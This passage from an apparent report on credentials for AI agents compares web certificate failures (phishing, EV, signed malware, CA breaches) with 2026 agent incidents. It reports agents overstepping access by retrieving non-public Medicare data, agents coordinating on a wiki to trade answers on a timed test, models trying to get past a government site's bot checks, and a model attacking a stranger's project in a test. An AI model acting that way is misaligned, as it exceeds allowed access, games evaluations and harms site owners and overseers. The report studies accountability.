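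Let's Encrypt replied that its policy did not allow it to revoke certificates over suspected phishing, and that Google's list protects users better. This argument has some merit, because an authority that checks who controls an address has no special knowledge of what the site does. But industry rules require authorities to revoke misused certificates, and many users believe the browser's padlock means a site is honest.

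It is less clear that certificates make phishing more effective. Kim and colleagues found that 85.1% of successful phishing campaigns against one financial company used certificates. But APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2021) found that 83% of all phishing sites used encrypted connections by early 2021, so the successful campaigns may have used certificates about as often as phishing sites in general.

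### Certificates that name a company

Extended validation (EV) certificates were meant to tell people more about who runs a website. The certificate authority checks that a registered company is behind the site, confirms its address and telephone number, and calls the applicant, which takes days or weeks. Browsers used to show the company's name next to the web address, so customers could notice if it was missing from a fake site.

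*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) tested whether customers notice when the company name is missing. For two weeks in January 2019, Google's Chrome browser hid the name from a random 1% of its users and showed it as usual to another 1%. Each group included millions of people. To the first group, a real bank's site looked the same as a perfect copy without an EV certificate.

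Hiding the name hardly changed what users did. They submitted forms at almost the same rate (43.49% with the name hidden and 43.45% with it showing) and were about equally willing to let Chrome fill in their card details. They clicked for information about the site less often when the name was hidden, on 0.02% of page loads instead of 0.25%. The experiment didn't cover fake sites with an obviously wrong address, where a missing name might prompt a closer look.

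A company name can also mislead. One researcher set up a company called "Stripe, Inc." in a different US state from the well-known payment firm and got an EV certificate for it. Another got one for a company called "Identity Verified". Thompson and colleagues therefore showed 1,242 people in the US and UK a login page for PayPal or HSBC. In some cases, the company's name appeared beside the wrong country code, such as Russia's. At most 8% of any group remarked on the code, and the wrong code made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt logging in.

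In 2019, two browser makers decided to stop showing the certificate holder's name from Extended Validation (EV) certificates in the address bar. Chromium, the project behind Chrome, announced that version 77 would move the name to a panel behind the padlock, and *Intent to Ship* (Hofmann, 2019) announced a similar change for Firefox 70. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had discussed a proposal stating that there was "little evidence" that EV improved security or that users understood it.

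The checks may still have kept many criminals out. Saltaformaggio and Konte (2019), in *Understanding the Role of Extended Validation Certificates in Internet Abuse*, linked only 382 of 2.6 million domains with EV certificates to abuse. That is 0.015%, but they reported a rate below 0.013% because of a mistake in their statistical test. They give no rate for domains without EV, so their figures can't show that EV domains are safer. Sectigo, which sells certificates, hosts the paper on its website. PhishLabs' *Breaking Down Phishing Site TLDs and Certificate Abuse in Q1* (2021) provides better evidence. It found only 11 phishing sites with EV certificates in three months, all of them legitimate sites that attackers had broken into.

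Criminals could get extended validation certificates. Maimon, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Extended Validation in the Dark Web*, bought three valid certificates for companies that didn't exist. The sellers had deceived two of the ten leading certificate authorities with false paperwork, and they charged far more than an ordinary certificate costs. Phishers had little reason to pay that much, because customers ignored the company name.

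### Signed malware

Software developers sign their programs too. Some systems refuse to run unsigned programs, and antivirus software often skips signed ones, so a valid signature is valuable to malware authors.

*Certified Malware*, a 2017 paper by Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, measured how often malware carried a code-signing certificate. The researchers examined more than 150,000 malware samples from 2014 and found 325 with signatures, according to Threatpost's *Assessing Weaknesses in Public Key Infrastructure*. Security Affairs' *Malware signed with stolen Digital code-signing certificates continues to bypass security software* reports that 189 of these had valid signatures and 136 had malformed ones. Signed malware made up only about 0.2% of the sample, but some of the most damaging attacks have used it, including Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment.

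Attackers get malicious code signed in several ways. Stuxnet's creators used keys stolen from honest companies. The malicious version of CCleaner, a popular clean-up tool, carried the developer's genuine signature. Other attackers obtain certificates in the name of a company they control or buy them from a vendor. *Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Gates and colleagues, 2018) investigated four leading black-market vendors.

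The main defence against compromised certificates is revocation, and it often fails. According to slides for *The Broken Shield* (2018), two-thirds of compromised certificates had not been revoked. The paper itself (Kim, Kwon et al., 2018) reports that some computers kept trusting revoked certificates because they never received notice of the revocation.

They also found that authorities set the wrong revocation dates. A developer's older programs should keep working after its signing key is stolen, so revocation cancels only signatures made after a chosen date. Suppose a thief steals a key on 1 March and signs malware on 10 March. If the authority revokes the certificate from 1 April, the malware's signature remains valid.

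The signed ratings in FIRE's certified reputation component have the same weakness. If someone steals a past customer's key and uses it to sign glowing references for the dealer, the café owner's agent needs the time of the theft to decide which of that customer's ratings to discard.

### When the issuer itself fails

Attackers can also break into an authority and issue certificates to themselves, as happened in 2011 at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority. Kim and colleagues recount in their phishing study that someone then used the false certificates to intercept connections to Google in Iran. Google wasn't DigiNotar's customer, but browsers accepted a certificate for any website from any authority on their built-in lists, so the weakest authority put every site at risk.

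The same would be true of an agent that accepts credentials from many issuers. If it trusts 50 issuers and each has a 1% chance of a break-in each year, the chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. Restricting what each issuer may vouch for would limit the damage. A business registry could sign claims about companies in its own country, for example, but not claims about models.

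Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities within weeks, and it went bankrupt. Removing a large authority is harder, because every website that uses its certificates must replace them or stop working properly. When Google lost confidence in Symantec, one of the largest authorities, it phased out Chrome's support for Symantec's certificates in stages that ended in October 2018. An issuer with millions of customers can therefore expect a gentler punishment than a small one.

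The other major remedy is certificate transparency, a system of public logs:

1. An authority submits each new certificate to a log.
2. The log's operator returns a signed promise to publish it.
3. Browsers such as Chrome reject certificates that lack these promises.
4. Website owners search the logs for certificates that they never requested.

Each log combines the hashes of its entries into a single hash. If the operator deleted an entry, that hash would no longer match the copies that others had saved.

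The logs make a false certificate hard to keep secret, though they don't prevent one from being issued. Kim and colleagues also used 13 of the logs to find certificates from phishing sites that had long since disappeared. In *Finding Phish in a Haystack*, Drichel, Drury and colleagues (2021) searched logs for signs of phishing sites that attackers were still setting up, before any blocklist could include them.

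A log of agent credentials would let the espresso dealer discover that an impostor had obtained one in its name. It would be less useful against a false claim about a model. If the dealer lied to the hosting firm about which model it runs, the dealer would be best placed to spot the false entry but would not want to report it. A public log could also reveal which model each business uses, which some would prefer to keep private.

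### Lessons for agent credentials

The hosting firm in the espresso case is in much the same position as TRUSTe, because the dealer pays it but the café owner bears the loss if the credential is false. Browser makers could discipline certificate authorities because a site loses visitors when browsers reject its certificate. Payment networks might discipline the issuers of shopping agents' credentials in a similar way, but so far no organisation does this for claims about models.

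TRUSTe's record also shows how a trust model can go wrong. Suppose an untrustworthy site earns a rating of −1 in FIRE and a trustworthy one +1. A rule learned from Edelman's data would predict a rating of 0.89 for sites with the seal and 0.95 for sites without it. FIRE would treat 0.89 as strong evidence in a site's favour, so the seal would raise the score of a site with bad ratings when it should lower it.

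Proof of identity doesn't show that the holder will behave well, either. The certificates for pyp-al.com and the second Stripe were both accurate. They could help an investigator, but they gave customers no reason to expect honest treatment.

### Where agents differ from websites and software

People ignored the company names in EV certificates, but software can check every field every time. An agent meant to pay the well-known Stripe could compare the registration number in the certificate with the known one and reject another company with the same name. Mao and colleagues found that language models can mistake a verified label for a sign of good advice, so ordinary code should make the comparison. The check also requires a known registration number, and the café owner's agent has no prior record of the dealer.

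Closer checking would also make a credential more valuable to criminals. Suppose a fake shop attracts 2,000 buyers and takes $100 from each one it deceives. A certificate that nobody checks earns the shop nothing extra. If buyers' agents require one and 5% of the buyers then pay, the certificate brings in $10,000, which would cover a shell company and its paperwork. The low rate of abuse among EV certificates may therefore not last in a market where machines rely on them.

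Signed software is also more stable than agents. Every copy of a program with a given hash contains the same code, so a laboratory that finds malware in one copy can warn everyone. But two agents with the same model hash may have opposite instructions, and a single agent may behave well in a small sale and badly in a large one.

This makes it harder to decide when to revoke. A page that imitates a bank's login screen is plainly fraudulent, but a single false answer about a boiler could be an honest mistake. Suppose a careful agent misdescribes 1% of machines and a deceptive one 5%, and that buyers report every case. After 20 sales, an issuer that revokes a credential on the first complaint would have cut off 18% of careful agents and missed 36% of deceptive ones. Waiting for more complaints would spare more careful agents, but more buyers would lose money.

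## Incidents, disputes and rules about who stands behind an agent

An accurate certificate should help an investigator find out who was responsible after something goes wrong, although it is a poor guide to how its holder will behave. Several incidents involving agents provide a first test of whether certificates would help investigators. The relevant questions in each are how people identified the operator, how long this took, and whether a credential would have changed the outcome.

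### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without all the safeguards of its public products. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, quotes the company's description of one task, which was to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. Early on 19 June, the agent failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files.

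Australia learned who was responsible because OpenAI reported itself. After another incident in July, the company began reviewing its earlier training and test runs, and its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email about a day and a half later.

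| Stage | Length | Could a credential have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days | Yes, if Services Australia had noticed the visit and looked up the name |
| From that record to the email | At least 29 days | No |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | No |

If OpenAI had signed the agent's requests, a staff member who spotted them on 19 June could have contacted the company that day. But according to the timeline, Services Australia started investigating only after it read the email, and a signature in a log helps only once someone reads the log. The later delays were not caused by uncertainty about identity, because OpenAI already knew whose agent it was.

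The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It recommends that the government consider requiring such incidents to be reported within a fixed time. A deadline of three days after discovery, for example, would have required OpenAI to send its email almost four weeks earlier.

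A credential probably wouldn't have kept the agent out either, because the portal was open to the public. According to Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, archived code from the site directed visitors to an entry point that required no password, so the agent may not have needed to hack anything. But OpenAI said in an email that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions and had created a test file there, which suggests that it did more than read a public page. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs when Martin wrote in late September.

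OpenAI's account also changed. The email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. The statement Gibson quotes, made less than three weeks later, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. By then Australia knew the operator's name, but it still depended on the operator to learn what the agent had done.

Two of the other visits OpenAI's agents made to Australian sites show how an access check can succeed without identifying anyone. In one, the agents found an exposed access key, a bearer secret that works for whoever holds it, and used it to query a Victorian health agency's reporting system. In the other, they collected statistics from the national health institute through third-party browsing and download services, so a signature on those requests might have identified the browsing service instead of OpenAI.

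### Agents that nobody had claimed

Attribution was harder when thousands of agents used a little-visited German wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes them as "believed to be OpenAI's". According to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, researchers identified nearly 17,000 edits by agents, about 98.5% of which came from Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI often uses Azure, but so do many other companies, so the addresses alone are weak evidence that the agents were OpenAI's.

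This is the incident in which a credential would have helped investigators most. If the agents' web requests had been signed, the wiki's owner could have confirmed within minutes who operated them. But OpenAI would have had to sign requests from agents it never meant the public to encounter. ICT Business also reports that OpenAI had learned of the activity weeks earlier and had not disclosed it.

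Volunteers continue to look for such agents. *Incident Investigations*, a collection from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, includes an October 2026 case, summarized as "Model and operator unknown", in which agents searched historical newspapers through a web-scanning service. Another case names the models, including Grok 4.5 and MiniMax M3, that tried to get past an American government website's registration and bot checks during benchmark runs. Investigators did not establish that any attempt succeeded. The models' names don't identify who ran the benchmark.

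Many commercial agents don't identify themselves either. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that most did not disclose by default that they were AI. Some were designed to imitate a person browsing the web. The sample consists of well-known products, so it can't be used to estimate a rate for all agents. Disclosing that an agent is AI is also a smaller step than naming its operator.

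### Amazon and Perplexity

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop for its user. Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026) describes Amazon's complaint that Perplexity failed to disclose when the assistant was shopping for someone. Amazon already knew which company was behind the assistant, but it wanted to recognise the assistant's individual visits.

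The case has gone back and forth:

- In March 2026 a district court barred the assistant from Amazon accounts. According to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*, the court found strong evidence that Perplexity had accessed password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation.
- On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban and sent the case back to the district court.
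- Amazon then asked the full appeals court to reconsider. On 10 September the court left the August ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains the August ruling. The main federal anti-hacking law applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges treated the assistant as a tool and held that the person who "accesses" Amazon is the user. Their reasoning depended partly on how Comet works:

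1. The browser runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon, like any other browser.
2. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions for the next step. They never contact Amazon directly.

The judges held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions does not, by itself, count as entering Amazon's servers. The result might therefore differ for an agent that runs on its operator's own server and contacts the shop from there. The decision is also preliminary. It addressed only whether Amazon was likely to win, and it did not settle whether an agent must identify itself.

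A credential would have let Amazon identify Comet's visits, but it would not have settled whether Amazon could refuse them. A delegation token or mandate proves the customer's permission, and the dispute was about Amazon's. A credential would also have made Comet easy to block, so Perplexity had good reason not to offer one. Operators are likely to identify their agents where this gets them better treatment, but not where a website would use the information to turn them away.

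Amazon can still set conditions in its terms of service, but if the user is the one who accesses the site, Amazon may have to enforce those terms against its own customers. According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026), the court also said that a ban would reduce consumer choice and needlessly hold back a new technology.

### A known operator and a wrong answer

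In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, everyone knew the operator from the start. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction after buying a ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund.

In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages. A credential would have added nothing, because the airline's name was on the website. The tribunal held the airline accountable, but only after 15 months and only because Moffatt pursued a claim that many customers would have dropped. The café owner would also have to decide whether to pursue a claim over a $500 deposit.

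Knowing who is behind an agent doesn't prevent harm in other settings either. When Claude Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project in the UK institute's test, the institute knew which model it was using.

We can't tell from these incidents how often a credential would help. Most of them became public because somebody found a likely operator. An operator credential might be most useful against a fraudster whose agent takes deposits and disappears, but such cases leave no apology or court ruling to study. The reports also don't describe any of these agents presenting a signed credential, so we can only guess what one would have changed. A register would provide better evidence if it recorded, for every reported incident, whether the agent had a credential and how long it took to trace the operator.

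### Binding rules and guidance

Few laws deal with an agent's identity directly. Much of what official bodies have published consists of plans or advice.

| Source | Force | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |
| EU e-commerce directive | Law, through each member state's legislation | Online businesses must publish their name, address and contact details |
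| Australia's response to the Medicare breach | Government plan | Companies would have to report AI breaches, with a new regulator to oversee them |
| US intelligence community's identity system | Internal plan | A common way to identify people, devices and agents |
| NIST's statement of August 2026 | Advice | A strong identity foundation for agents |

The AI Act's disclosure duty covers systems that interact directly with people. It is unclear whether the duty applies when the dealer's sales agent deals only with the café owner's shopping agent. Even if it does, a message such as "I am an AI assistant" satisfies it without naming the operator. The older e-commerce directive is more useful to the café owner because it requires a business to identify itself, whether its replies come from a person or a model. But the directive doesn't require a signature that the shopping agent could check,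 and a fraudster can publish a false name.

Australia plans to regulate AI companies' conduct, as The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reported on 10 November. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the government plans "significant penalties". The government intends to introduce legislation in 2027, so companies have no new duty yet. Compulsory reporting would address the delay that mattered most in the Medicare case, but it wouldn't help if an operator never discovered what its agent did or decided to hide it.

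In the United States, Doug Cossa, the intelligence community's chief information officer, wants a common identity system that includes agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) compares the idea to a digital birth certificate. Cossa argues that agencies used to give each user and device as little access as possible, but an agent that works independently needs access to everything its task involves. He concludes that an agency must identify an agent before deciding what it may do.

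Cossa said in August that no such system yet covered all the agencies, but his office planned to begin pilots in the autumn. The agencies have an easier problem than the café owner because one government can issue the identities, set the rules and discipline whoever breaks them, whereas a shopping agent and an unknown dealer have no shared employer to do this.

NIST, the American standards agency, makes a similar case to businesses. In the blog post *Back to the Future*, Fisher (2026) argues that agents need a strong identity foundation now that businesses and customers are deploying them so quickly. The post is not legally binding, but NIST's advice can influence what buyers and insurers demand.

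### Developer, operator or user

These cases and proposals differ on who should be responsible for an agent's actions. The Ninth Circuit attributed them to the user, at least in deciding who had accessed a computer. The Canadian tribunal held the operator responsible. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had developed the model, operated the agent and set the task, so there was no other party to hold responsible.

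The argument for holding the user or owner responsible is that this person starts the agent and benefits from its work. Ramil and colleagues want every agent's actions tied to a responsible person through a signed, time-limited delegation, with collateral pledged in advance. They reject a rival design that settles disputes by a vote afterwards, because a single bad decision by an agent can empty a fund at once. Their scheme applies to agents that act without specific human approval, but the owner of such an agent has the least control over each decision and usually can't inspect the model.

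According to the Australian review, one reason to place more responsibility on developers is that they can see more of their models' abilities, behaviour and emerging risks than anyone else. The review calls for regulation that makes safety as attractive as speed, with real consequences for harmful conduct. EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reports that the review's 18 recommendations include possible changes to criminal law for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct by their AI.

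A legal duty to prevent harm could matter more than a credential. The American anti-hacking law requires intentional access, and OpenAI says it never intended its agent to enter the portal. A signature that names the company identifies a defendant but doesn't prove intent. Under a duty to prevent harm, a court wouldn't need proof of intent and could ask whether the company took reasonable care, much as it would under the negligence rule that Shavell studied.

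A credential that named all the parties would give the café owner a list of people to pursue. To divide the blame, a court would also need evidence of what went wrong. Suppose the owner pays $2,000 for a machine and its boiler turns out to be cracked:

| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system prompt told the agent to hide defects | The dealer | The prompt, with a hash that matches the attested one |
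| The model ignored an instruction to disclose defects | The developer, though the dealer could have tested the agent | The prompt, the attested weights and a signed transcript |
| The hosting firm secretly used a cheaper model that made mistakes | The hosting firm | Attestation, or a second run of the same request |
| The shopping agent exceeded the owner's instructions | The shopping service | The mandate |
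| The owner approved a machine whose listing mentioned the crack | The café owner | The signed cart and the owner's approval |

An ordinary identity credential would supply only the parties' names. Most of the other evidence has to exist before the dispute begins, and the company under suspicion would hold much of it. This was a problem in the Medicare case, where outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's changing account of its own agent. A court could order a dealer to produce its system prompt, but without a hash recorded earlier, the dealer could hand over a more honest version than the one it used.

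Who is liable also affects how much money the owner gets. Suppose a court finds the dealer 70% responsible for the $2,000 loss and the developer 30%, but the dealer has only $800. If each pays no more than its own share, the owner receives $800 from the dealer and $600 from the developer, for a total of $1,400. If the law lets the owner collect the whole loss from either party, the developer pays the $1,200 the dealer can't cover, twice its own share, and the owner recovers the full $2,000.

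The second rule eases the judgment-proof problem by making a richer company cover what the dealer can't pay. A developer that might have to pay for its customers' misconduct also has a reason to vet operators before selling them access to a model, and an equally good reason to keep its name off the operators' credentials.
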